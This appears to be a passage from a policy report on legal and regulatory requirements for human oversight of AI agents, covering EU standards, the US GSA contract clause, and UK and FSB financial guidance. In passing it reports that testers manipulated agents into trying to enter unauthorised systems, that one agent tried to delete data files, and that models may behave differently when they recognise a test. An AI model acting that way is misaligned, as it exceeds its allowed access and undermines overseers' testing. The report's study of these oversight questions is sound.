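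A harmonised standard may have trouble supplying that last number. Under another of the Commission's criteria, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. A standard could therefore easily require the software firm to provide a forced-error mode, but would have difficulty requiring the logistics company's recruiter to find 18 errors out of 20. The criterion can't be absolute, because the draft itself has a clause on the competence of people who review biometric matches, and the first standard that the Commission cited for the AI Act is about how companies organise themselves.

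### The international alternative

Outside the EU process, the international standards organisations ISO and IEC are drafting ISO/IEC 42105, "Guidance for human oversight of AI systems". Its public enquiry in Germany ran until 16 February 2026, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025).

The document is guidance, so it contains recommendations but no requirements that a certifier could certify against. Even if the software firm followed every recommendation, it could not obtain a meaningful certificate of conformity.

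ISO/IEC 42105 would not give the firm a presumption of conformity with Article 14 either. The Commission has already found ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on AI management systems, unsuitable for meeting the Act's rules on quality management, even though that standard does contain requirements. This was partly because "risk" means something different in the standard than in the Act.

The two oversight drafts may still have a lot in common, since some of the same experts may work on both. In Germany, the same DIN group on trustworthiness is responsible for both texts.

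### The dispute over speed

A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry and then a formal vote by the national standards bodies that are members of CEN and CENELEC. In October 2025 the two organisations adopted a faster procedure for the AI Act standards, which they describe in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments before the public enquiry.

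If the enquiry result is positive, the members can skip the formal vote. Comments from the enquiry are then held for the next version of the standard. For example, if someone correctly pointed out in September that the clause on reversal lacked a time limit, the first version could still be published without one.

*Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, reports that several committee members warned that the procedure could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Supporters considered it a fair balance because the enquiry remains open to everyone. CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary. According to CMS, the accelerated drafts concern trustworthiness, datasets and bias. The oversight draft is probably one of them, because it belongs to the trustworthiness framework.

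The critics' case has become stronger since then. CEN and CENELEC chose the faster procedure when the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, though even their target, the last quarter of 2026, was later than that. Lawmakers have since postponed the duties to December 2027 at the earliest, which leaves time for a formal vote and for dealing with comments. Waiting would still leave providers less time to adapt their products, but a vague clause in the first version could shape those products for years. By early December 2026, no finished version of the oversight standard had appeared.

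### The dispute over who writes it

Outsiders can't easily find out who wrote the draft. StandICT.eu names three experts involved in it, two of them convenors, and gives their countries but not their employers. The committee's internal platform shows no affiliation for an expert except the national standards body that appointed them. The code of conduct also restricts what participants may reveal about each other's identity or affiliation.

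Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that complained to the European Ombudsman, argued that a few large companies dominate the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, and to make consultants name their clients.

In its reply, the European Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is limited evidence against the charge of dominance, because a headcount doesn't measure who drafts the clauses or has time to attend every meeting, and "independents" may include consultants who work for industry.

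Groups representing small businesses, consumers, trade unions and environmental interests also take part, with EU funding. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all the working groups, while the environmental group seems mostly to observe.

The Commission defended industry's role, arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of standards. It rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because they would exclude companies that provide AI systems. That is a reasonable objection to banning those companies' employees, but a poor argument for keeping their affiliations secret, since an expert from a large AI company could contribute just as much if their employer were disclosed.

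The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission in April 2026 that transparency was a significant issue because harmonised standards form part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights. The EU's Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in access to finished standards, but had not ruled on access to minutes or lists of participants. The public should therefore be able to read the oversight standard once the Commission cites it, but may never learn who proposed a particular clause.

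Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Anjinho accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of their work, but encouraged it to press them for more transparency and made several suggestions.

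The secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the companies' guidelines influenced the standard. Outsiders have no reliable way to know whether an employee of Microsoft or Google helped write the clause on overrides.

### The first standard with legal effect

The Commission has so far cited one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, on quality management. It did so on 14 October 2026 in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. A week later, the European Parliament reported that all the other standards requested for the Act were still under development.

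EN 18286 changes rather little for human oversight, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) states that "this standard changes everything". It mainly supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning organised procedures for developing, checking and documenting their products. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the standard addresses measures on human oversight, but a company can have an excellent procedure for designing a stop button and still design a bad one. A software firm that follows EN 18286 will still have to show separately that a recruiter can oversee its hiring agent.

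EN 18286 also went through a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026 according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), so the oversight draft may get one too. If the final text is unsatisfactory, the Commission can refuse to cite it and could write its own technical rules, known as common specifications. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any but would reconsider if the standards fell short. Even after the Commission cites a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

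EN 18286 reached the Official Journal just under a year after its public enquiry began on 30 October 2025. At the same pace, the oversight standard would gain legal effect in late July 2027. Providers of hiring agents would then have about four months to adapt their products before Article 14 applies to them.

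## The US government's contract clause for AI systems

The US government can impose conditions on AI companies without passing a law, because it is one of their customers. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which federal agencies buy goods and services, including software. Since 19 October 2026, its new contracts for systems based on large language models have had to include clause 552.239-7001. The clause binds suppliers more than a year before Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to anyone.

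Most of the clause protects the government's data. Two drafts also required suppliers to provide a means of human oversight, but press coverage of the final text does not show whether it includes that requirement.

### The March draft

GSA issued the draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, on 6 March 2026. Its paragraph on oversight requires the contractor to "provide a means for the Government to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". If a system reasons, looks things up or works as an agent before it answers, it must also summarise those intermediate steps. The summary must be available in the output, in an audit trail and, where applicable, on the user's screen.

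Suppose a federal agency buys an agent to book staff travel, and an employee asks for a trip to a conference in Lisbon. The summary would have to list the agent's main actions and decision points, such as searching four airlines and ruling out fares above the agency's limit. If the product used a cheap model to search and a stronger one to compare fares, it would have to record each switch and the reason for it. It would also have to name its sources, with direct links and relevant excerpts, so that a travel manager could open the fare conditions the agent relied on.

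This requirement is unusually specific. A tester could give the agent a task and check whether the summary appears and the links work. The wording is also mandatory, whereas the Model Context Protocol only recommends that a person be able to refuse a tool call. The draft let an agency and its supplier renegotiate several other parts of the clause for a particular order, but not this one.

The agency would also own the system's records. The draft counts logs and any action the system produces as the government's data, and it requires suppliers to provide tools for keeping detailed records of how the system processes that data. A supplier could not withhold the log of a disputed booking by claiming that it owned the log.

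In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Coalition Comment on Proposed GSAR 552.239 7001* (2026), a group of organisations outside government called the paragraph "a strong and necessary provision" and asked GSA to keep it.

### Traceability without a stop button

Nearly all the detail in the draft clause concerns traceability, and the draft doesn't define oversight or intervention. An agent that bought a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city could meet the traceability requirements by fully and accurately explaining how it chose the ticket.

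Under the draft clause, a booking agent doesn't have to ask anyone before it pays. The draft doesn't require a stop button, so it doesn't test how quickly the agent stops or what state it leaves the booking in. It also doesn't mention undoing an action, the competence of the person in charge or automation bias, all of which the EU AI Act covers in some form.

An agency could argue that a product nobody can interrupt provides no "means" of intervention. That seems reasonable, but the supplier could reply that the agency is free to close its account. The draft lets the government suspend its use of a system, but this contractual right is of little use to an employee who sees the agent entering the wrong date and has ten seconds to prevent the payment.

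The clause's privacy rules could make oversight harder. The March draft restricted the supplier's staff from reviewing government data except where strictly necessary, and the June revision called for automated controls that keep people from seeing it in normal operation. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that staff on many service contracts have to read a model's outputs to do their jobs. Read literally, the rule could stop a travel contractor's employees from checking the agent's bookings. GSA probably didn't intend this, and the Coalition thought the rule was written for companies that run the underlying infrastructure.

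### Where the wording came from

The oversight paragraph appears to come from White House instructions to agencies, not from the technology companies' guidelines. In March 2024, the White House budget office's memorandum M-24-10 told agencies to provide additional "human oversight, intervention, and accountability" when they used AI in ways that could significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had to identify which decisions an AI system could not make without this oversight. If a person could not intervene in time, the system needed a fail-safe to limit the harm.

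M-25-21 replaced that memorandum in April 2025. It kept the phrase but shortened agencies' duty to ensuring oversight suitable for "high-impact" uses and a fail-safe where practicable. GSA's March draft cites M-25-21 in another paragraph, and its phrase differs from the memorandum's only in the last noun, so GSA probably copied it.

But GSA changed the meaning when it replaced "accountability" with "traceability." Accountability requires a person who answers for the decision, whereas traceability requires only a record of how the system reached it. The travel agent can keep an excellent record even if nobody at the agency is responsible for reading it.

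M-25-21 binds the agency that uses the AI system, and the GSA clause binds the company that supplies it. Neither duty achieves much without the other. The EU AI Act divides the duties in roughly the same way, with Article 26 binding the user and Article 14 binding the supplier.

The memorandum's oversight duty applies when an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects, such as refusing someone a benefit, so it would rarely apply to travel bookings. The March draft instead covered any contract for AI capabilities. An agency must stop using a high-impact system if it doesn't meet the memorandum's minimum practices for that system, but the agency's chief AI officer can waive individual practices. Enforcement therefore stays largely within the executive branch.

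### The June revision

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June 2026. It applied only to large language models that process government data. It excluded models embedded in common products, such as word processors, and models incidental to what the agency was buying.

The revised clause kept the oversight requirement. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the model had to be able to summarise its reasoning from input to output and make the record auditable, including when it worked as an agent. It describes a means for the government to "oversee and trace" AI processes. It does not mention intervention, but it is a lawyers' paraphrase, so GSA may well have kept the word in the clause itself.

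Suppliers complained that the requirement went too far. Many of them build products on another company's model, and the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued that these suppliers could not make the developer disclose intermediate steps in the detail the draft required. If the travel agent ran on a commercial model whose developer gave customers only a brief summary of those steps, the company selling the agent would have only that summary to pass on.

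Other commenters thought the requirement didn't go far enough. According to Alston & Bird (2026), some warned at a public session on 14 July that summaries of intermediate steps could give officials a false sense of security, and asked for access to the unsummarised reasoning. Even the full reasoning would be an imperfect guide, as OpenAI had warned in 2023.

Both complaints can be true, since a reseller may struggle to obtain a summary that a developer could easily produce, and the summary may still mislead the official who reads it. The June draft would have made fuller access harder to obtain because it added an exception for trade secrets. A developer could have used this exception to withhold its models' complete reasoning if it regarded that reasoning as a trade secret.

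Lawyers also disagree about whether the revision kept a rule that affects an agent's own safeguards. The March draft barred AI systems from refusing to produce an output on the basis of their supplier's discretionary policies. A supplier might worry that this would forbid refusals like those of OpenAI's Operator, which declines some high-risk tasks. Pullin and colleagues report that GSA removed the rule in June, but Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, list it among the provisions that stayed largely the same.

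### The text in force

GSA issued the final version at the end of September as a class deviation, a policy that departs from the agency's published regulations for a whole category of contracts. Government contracting officers could use it immediately and had to use it from 19 October. They can also add it to existing contracts. The deviation remains policy until GSA withdraws it or adopts it through formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

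The final clause covers agents. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists "agentic system" among the products the clause covers, provided that the language model is a material feature and handles government data. The agency's AI travel agent would qualify.

Whether the agent still has to summarise its steps is much less certain. Will describes the new scope, the government's tests, suspension, liability and the duties of subcontractors, but doesn't mention human oversight, audit trails or intermediate steps. This is weak evidence that GSA dropped the requirement, because the article concentrates on what changed and would have had little reason to mention a paragraph that GSA left alone. But GSA cut a good deal from the June draft, so a paragraph's presence in both drafts doesn't mean that it survived.

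GSA decided not to publish a line-by-line list of changes, which makes the versions harder to compare. The clause that applies is the one attached to GSA's memo RGO-2026-01. An agency that wants a record of its AI travel agent's steps, or a stop function, would be wise to specify it in the order instead of relying on the drafts.

The final text requires suppliers to provide guidance, documentation and technical capability where compliance depends on how the agency sets up the model, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. If the clause still contains the oversight paragraph, this provision would strengthen it, because a supplier could not sell an agent with its audit trail switched off and leave the agency to find the setting.

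### What suppliers won

Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that objected to the June draft in their comments, and that major complaints included the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the "unbiased AI principles". Those principles come from a 2025 executive order and called for truthful and politically neutral models. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule altogether.

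Suppliers obtained many of the changes they asked for, as the table shows.

| | March draft | June draft | Text in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, with exceptions | Products the government buys in which a language model is a material feature |
| Human oversight | Means of oversight, intervention and traceability, with summaries of steps | Kept, according to Pullin and colleagues | Not established |
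| Other companies in the supply chain | Contractor responsible for all of them | Due diligence, with duties for four defined roles | Best efforts, with duties for subcontractors that handle government data |
| Reporting breaches of the clause | No general duty | Any known breach, within 72 hours | Material breaches, within 72 hours |
| Accuracy and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure both | Must ensure both | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
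| Suspension | Until performance issues are resolved | Until performance issues are resolved | At any time |
| Liability for decommissioning costs | No cap | Cap set in each contract | At most 25 per cent of the affected order |

Some of these changes are easy to trace to a comment. At the July session, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, proposed a three-part test for deciding which records reveal how the government works. The final definition of "government usage context" uses almost the same criteria, according to *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026). Nvidia had written that obligations should depend on who handles the data, not who made the model, and subcontractors' duties now depend on whether they handle government data. GSA may have reached the second idea independently, but the public can compare the comments with the result. Nobody outside the European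 standards committee can make that comparison for the draft on human oversight.

The final clause also exempts AI that contractors use only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement had asked for a similar exemption because the June draft could have applied to a consultant who used a chatbot to polish a report. The concession is sensible, but it also exempts some agents. If a contractor uses its own agent to arrange a conference and delivers only the finished programme, the clause gives the agency no say over how anyone supervises that agent.

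Suppliers got only part of what they wanted. The government can now suspend a system without citing a performance problem, and it kept the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she didn't know exactly what the phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials could still use the accuracy requirement to put political pressure on a vendor, but that the shorter text gave them less room to do so.

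### How the government enforces it

The clause takes precedence over a supplier's terms of service when the two conflict, even if a user has accepted those terms by clicking a button. If the travel agent's standard terms allowed its maker to reuse the agency's itineraries for training, the clause would override that permission.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement identified a limit to that precedence in the June version. It settles conflicts between the government and its contractor, but does not change the contractor's separate agreement with the model's developer. Large developers offer standard terms and rarely negotiate them with individual customers. A small company selling the travel agent could therefore be required to give the government something it cannot get from the developer.

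The clause passes duties down the supply chain. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that contractors must extend it to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a language model that processes government data under the contract. Contractors show compliance through those subcontracts, signed statements from the subcontractors and records of their own checks. They must make their best efforts to vet and oversee subcontractors, which is easier to satisfy than the March version's full responsibility for every provider. This standard also gives a contractor a defence if it asked the right questions and received false answers.

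The government has the right, quoted by Will, to test the product itself with automated assessments of "bias, truthfulness, safety" and other factors it chooses. Under the March draft, suppliers had to provide tools for testing the system as government employees used it, and the government could keep its test questions secret. Secrecy makes it harder for a supplier to tune a model to the test, but it also means an honest supplier doesn't know what it has to achieve. The June draft therefore required the government to explain its decision if it terminated a contract for breach of the unbiased AI principles.

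These powers could partly make up for the missing stop test. The terms "safety" and "other factors" are broad enough to let an agency run automated tests of whether its AI travel agent stops when told to, and repeat them after every update. However, Alston & Bird reports that commenters at the July session warned that models may recognise a test and behave differently in normal use.

Updates are a particular problem with agents because a new model can behave differently even if the interface looks the same. Under the final clause, suppliers must report a material change that reduces safety guardrails or "behavioral constraints" within seven days of identifying it. If an update makes the travel agent buy tickets for up to 1,000 dollars without asking, when it previously asked about every purchase, that arguably relaxes a behavioural constraint, so the supplier should report it. But the agent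 may have bought many tickets before the supplier identifies the change.

The government can suspend the system at any time if a test or complaint reveals a problem. This is a strong power for a customer, since the agency doesn't have to win a case first, but it is a blunt way to supervise an agent. Suspending the travel agent stops every employee's bookings, including those of people halfway through a trip, so an agency that depends on the product will hesitate to do so.

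As a last resort, standard federal terms for commercial purchases let the government end a contract for cause if the supplier breaks its conditions. In both drafts, a supplier could also owe the cost of removing the system, but only for breaching the unbiased AI principles. A supplier could therefore have owed more for an agent that gave partisan answers than for one that nobody could interrupt. Under the cap in the final text, a supplier with a $2 million order would pay at most $500,000 towards removal.

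These consequences are available now, but only the government can impose them. A member of the public harmed by an agency's AI system is not a party to the contract and generally can't enforce it. How well the clause works therefore depends on the contracting officer who manages it, who may have no training in judging an agent's controls.

### NIST's framework and its work on agents

A contracting officer looking for a definition of adequate oversight might consult the AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It advises organisations to define and document how people oversee an AI system. It also calls for mechanisms to override or deactivate a system that behaves in ways inconsistent with its intended use, and for people to be responsible for those mechanisms. The second recommendation is much closer to a stop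 function than anything in GSA's oversight paragraph.

The framework is voluntary, and the March draft made little of it binding. The draft required suppliers to provide, on request, existing documentation "consistent with" NIST's guidelines. A company could comply by describing its product well, even if the description showed that users could stop the agent only by contacting the help desk.

GSA borrowed more from the framework's appendix that sorts the people and organisations involved in AI by their tasks. Letson and colleagues trace the four supply-chain roles in the June draft to this appendix. GSA removed the four definitions from the final text, but the tasks that now bring a subcontractor under the clause, such as AI design and AI deployment, still match the appendix. NIST's terms for these tasks have therefore become part of a binding contract, although its advice on deactivating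 a system is still voluntary.

In February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, encourages open protocols and funds research into agents' security and identity. At launch, the initiative outlined areas of work but set no requirements. An identity standard would help an agency establish which agent bought a ticket and on whose authority, but it would not determine when the agent has to ask before buying.

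If NIST defined a test for stopping an agent, GSA could make it binding by citing it in the clause, without waiting for Congress. GSA could remove the citation just as easily, because a class deviation lasts only as long as the agency wants.

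## Financial supervisors and agents that move money

Financial supervisors can make firms control their AI agents without writing new rules about AI. A bank already has legal duties towards its customers, and these apply whether an employee, an ordinary program or an agent moves the money. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, relied on such duties in a 24 November 2026 statement on agents. In October, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates national financial authorities, had recommended that firms decide in advance when an agent must ask a person for approval. This advice is more specific than the FCA's statement, but the FSB, unlike the FCA, cannot punish firms.

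### What the FCA expects of firms

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the regulator is mainly concerned about agents that move money, arrange loans or make investment decisions, rather than those that only provide information.

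A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for complying with the rules, even if another company supplied the agent. The firm should be able to show that it understands how much autonomy the agent has, what risks it creates, and which controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress. A bank that reviewed its agent's transfers only once a quarter would struggle to show that it manages those risks in real time. But in Albu's account, the FCA doesn't prescribe an approval prompt, a stop button or a spending limit.

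The FCA's expectations have legal force because they rest on two existing sets of rules. The first, the Consumer Duty, requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need, and support them in pursuing their financial objectives. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), for agents this includes working out how customers authorise transactions and whether they understand how much authority they have delegated. A firm with a confusing consent screen could therefore breach the Duty, even though the Duty doesn't mention agents.

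The other set of rules, the senior managers regime, makes named executives answerable for the parts of the business they run. If a firm breaks the rules, the FCA can fine the responsible executive for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The risk to their money and career gives executives a strong reason to ask how the agent works before approving its launch.

The FCA had already rejected calls for separate AI rules. Some respondents to a mortgage consultation asked for defined standards on transparency, suitability and liability for AI-generated advice. The FCA replied that the existing Consumer Duty and SMCR regimes could handle the risks, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Consumer Duty and SMCR already able to manage AI advice risks* (2025).

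The Mills Review, which the FCA launched in January 2026 to study AI in retail finance, came to a similar conclusion. The law firm Freshfields (2026) reports that the Review considered the current framework a strong foundation, but expected it to come under increasing pressure as AI systems begin acting on behalf of firms and consumers. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says both regimes will stay as they are, although the firm expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI. According to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, the Review said that firms using AI for fraud controls should keep meaningful human control where decisions affect fairness, accountability or customer harm.

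Broad duties cover agents that nobody had thought of when the FCA wrote them, but a firm can't be sure in advance whether its controls are good enough. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) tries to help with examples of good and poor practice, drawn from its supervision, its contact with industry and its testing schemes. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reported that the FCA said in this work that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. The examples are not rules, but a firm that copied a published example of poor practice would find it hard to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable.

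### Companies that don't consider themselves financial firms

The Consumer Duty applies only to firms the FCA regulates, and a technology company may not be one of them. The FCA warned that agents could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity", according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). A business that calls itself a technology provider may still need the FCA's authorisation if its agent provides payment services, gives financial advice or helps to arrange credit.

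A company can also become subject to regulation through a software update. An assistant that only displays savings rates might need no authorisation until its developer lets it open accounts and transfer money. Business Quarter notes that companies may have to repeat their assessment as they add capabilities. The FCA can act against a company that offers regulated services without authorisation, but Parliament decides which services are regulated.

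### The FSB's triggers for approval

In its final guidance, published on 15 October 2026, the FSB recommended more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and said firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). This resembles the Singapore Consensus idea of intervention points that depend on risk. The FSB said it had strengthened its advice on agents because of comments on its June draft, financial firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks involved.

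The June draft, the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), says firms could require human approval for high-risk actions or for steps outside the task that a person originally gave the agent. For agents that handle customers' money, it suggests approval by one or two people for transactions "above a certain value". It also suggests keeping an audit trail and denying agents direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute each payment. The draft doesn't set the value, so banks could choose very different ones.

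The FSB's draft also addresses people who approve everything. It calls oversight meaningful only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not mention incentives and requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. The FSB suggested judging staff partly on the quality of their oversight decisions, and investigating cases where they consistently approve what an agent recommends. A reviewer who approves 500 transfers in a row may be careless, or the agent may have made no mistakes, so a bank would have to check a sample of the transfers to find out.

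The final guidance contains 12 voluntary practices, which the FSB stressed are not binding international standards, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The draft describes the practices as a "menu" and words them as statements rather than commands. The tenth, for example, begins "Financial institutions implement appropriate and effective human oversight", without a "must" or "should". To turn this sentence into a rule, a national authority would have to add the command and define "appropriate".

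In the UK, the FCA could do that, and so could the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. They might not need a formal rule, because a supervisor can ask a bank how it chose its triggers and treat a poor answer as a sign of weak risk management. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) says the practices are likely to influence supervisors. In its July response to the consultation, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), an industry body, welcomed the FSB's efforts to promote a consistent approach across countries.

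### Approval or accountability

In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the FSB suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important than having a human in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

The FSB's June draft contains much of the argument for this view. It defines "human-in-the-loop" as human approval of every decision an AI system makes, which may suit a health insurance claim, where accuracy matters more than speed. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* explains that such approval is impractical for an agent that takes hundreds of intermediate steps. For highly autonomous systems, the draft therefore describes a "human-in-command", who sets limits on what the agent may do. Machines may do most of the monitoring, but firms and individuals "retain ultimate accountability".

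Holding senior managers accountable also puts pressure on the people who can change the system. If a bank's main safeguard is a clerk who approves 300 of an agent's transfers a day, the bank can blame the clerk when one goes wrong. A senior manager who has to answer for the same mistake can hire more reviewers, slow the agent down or withdraw it.

But accountability mostly takes effect after the harm, and the threat of a fine doesn't stop an agent from doing something nobody expected. In one FSB case study, a large life insurer's testers found that they could manipulate agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. DIGIT reports that one agent tried to delete data files. If the insurer had required approval for deletions, a person could have refused.

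The FSB became more cautious about agents between June and October. The draft had advised firms to adapt their staff controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". Reuters reports that the FSB removed this advice and warned instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This strengthens the case for approval, because a manager who relies on an agent's common sense as they would an employee's may not forbid something that no employee would try.

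The two approaches conflict less than the May headline implies. Scale is a strong reason not to require approval for every step, but a much weaker reason not to require it for a few large or irreversible ones. A firm also needs someone accountable for choosing which actions trigger approval, because a bank that sets its threshold at a million pounds would protect very few customers.

### Switching a customer's savings

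Suppose a customer asks their bank's agent to move 20,000 pounds of savings to whichever account pays the most interest. The agent picks another bank's account, which pays well but allows no withdrawals for a year, but the customer needs 8,000 pounds in March for a new roof.

With an approval threshold of 5,000 pounds, the agent would have to stop before making the transfer, however confident it was. An inspector could test this in minutes by requesting one transfer just below the limit and one just above it. The bank would also have to add up related payments, because otherwise the agent could move the money in five transfers of 4,000 pounds without approval.

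The threshold doesn't guarantee that anyone notices the mistake. The FSB's draft doesn't specify whether the customer or an employee should approve the payment. An employee, or even two, could check that the new account is genuine but wouldn't know about the roof. The customer knows about the roof, but might approve a prompt that shows only the amount and the interest rate. It would be better to require approval for any transfer that makes money hard to withdraw, with a prompt that shows when the customer can get it back. That would also protect someone with only 3,000 pounds.

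An accountability rule would let the bank choose its own safeguards. The bank could allow the agent to move all 20,000 pounds without a prompt if it could justify this to the FCA. Locking up money that a customer needs is a foreseeable harm, so the bank might restrict the agent to accounts with instant access, or have it ask the customer about upcoming expenses. Either could work better than a prompt. But if the bank chooses badly, the customer may not find out until March.

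If the agent belongs to the bank, the bank answers to the FCA for the error, and the senior manager responsible may have to as well. This applies even if a technology company built the agent, although the bank might recover some of its losses from that company under their contract. The customer's approval wouldn't automatically clear the bank, because the Consumer Duty requires the bank to give customers the information they need. The customer could complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation.

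Responsibility is less clear if the customer uses a technology company's agent to instruct the bank to pay. The FCA wants banks to work out how they would recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It also asks them to consider whether to accept such payments and what liabilities they would take on. If the technology company needed authorisation and didn't have it, the FCA can act against it, but that wouldn't release the customer's savings.

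UK payment law generally requires a bank to refund a payment that the customer did not authorise. Here the customer told the agent to move the money but did not tell it to lock the money away for a year, so the bank could reasonably argue that no refund is due. In its response to the FSB's consultation, Foveal Risk Advisory pointed out that the practice on human oversight covers how an institution monitors its own agents, but not what happens to a customer's payment rights when an agent acts. It asked the FSB to list liability for unauthorised actions by agents as a separate risk.

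Business Quarter reports that the FCA's separate guidance for consumers describes several ways to give an agent authority, such as approving each transaction or letting the agent act within preset limits. The FCA also encourages customers to find out what protection they would have if something went wrong. This advice is sensible, but it leaves customers to set the limits, and they probably know less than the developer about how often the agent makes mistakes.

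### Industry sources and sanctions

Little evidence suggests that the financial authorities took their expectations from the technology companies' design guidelines. The reference list in the FSB's June draft includes NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance and the MindForge Consortium, which wrote a handbook on managing AI risks, but no guidance from Microsoft, OpenAI or Anthropic. However, the FSB consulted financial firms and their technology vendors, so some of the technology companies' ideas may have reached it without a citation.

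The FSB uses some of the same terms as the European Commission's 2019 expert group, which the list doesn't cite either, but their meanings have changed. For the expert group, a "human on the loop" monitored a system as it ran, while for the FSB the person intervenes periodically or only when necessary.

Albu's article connects the FCA's statement to the Consumer Duty and to an earlier statement on personal AI agents by a group of UK digital regulators. It mentions no design guidelines and no firm that the FCA has punished for failing to supervise an agent. The lack of such an example is weak evidence that no case exists, because regulators don't normally list their fines in a statement of expectations. A future case might not look like an AI case, since the FCA could charge the firm with breaching the Consumer Duty.

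## Driver assistance, where interface design became a safety requirement

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot, its driver assistance system, did too little to keep drivers attentive. Financial supervisors could penalise a firm for supervising an agent badly, but here a regulator's investigation has already changed a product. In Europe, binding rules now set how many seconds a driver can look away from the road before the car must warn them.

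Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed, while the driver has to watch the road and step in when the system gets something wrong. Engineers call this level 2, or partial, automation. Drivers' failures to oversee the system are unusually well documented because many of the cars record video, braking and steering. Investigators can often work out when a hazard came into view and when the driver reacted, if at all. There is rarely such detailed evidence when a recruiter misses an AI hiring agent's mistake.

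### Limits that stayed voluntary

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), first tried to influence car interfaces with advice. In April 2013 it issued guidelines on the electronic devices that carmakers build into vehicles. It recommended that no task take drivers' eyes off the road for more than two seconds at a time or 12 seconds in total, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. A driver would have to be able to enter a destination, for example, in six two-second glances. NHTSA also recommended disabling some functions, such as typing text messages, unless the car is in park.

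These limits built on the existing guidelines of the Alliance, a carmakers' association, which NHTSA (2012) called a "starting point" in its proposal. Under the test for acceptable distraction, a task should take no more attention than tuning a radio. NHTSA adopted this industry idea and made it stricter. The accepted total had been 20 seconds, but newer research pointed to 12, the trade publication Radio World reported.

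NHTSA (2013) described its guidelines as "nonbinding, voluntary", so a carmaker could ignore them without a penalty. Changing evidence is a more likely reason for this than difficulty in testing the limits, since a laboratory can film a driver's eyes and time each glance. The best estimate for radio tuning had just fallen by 40 per cent, and tuning times differed substantially between vehicles. A regulator would find it hard to defend a binding limit that the next study might overturn.

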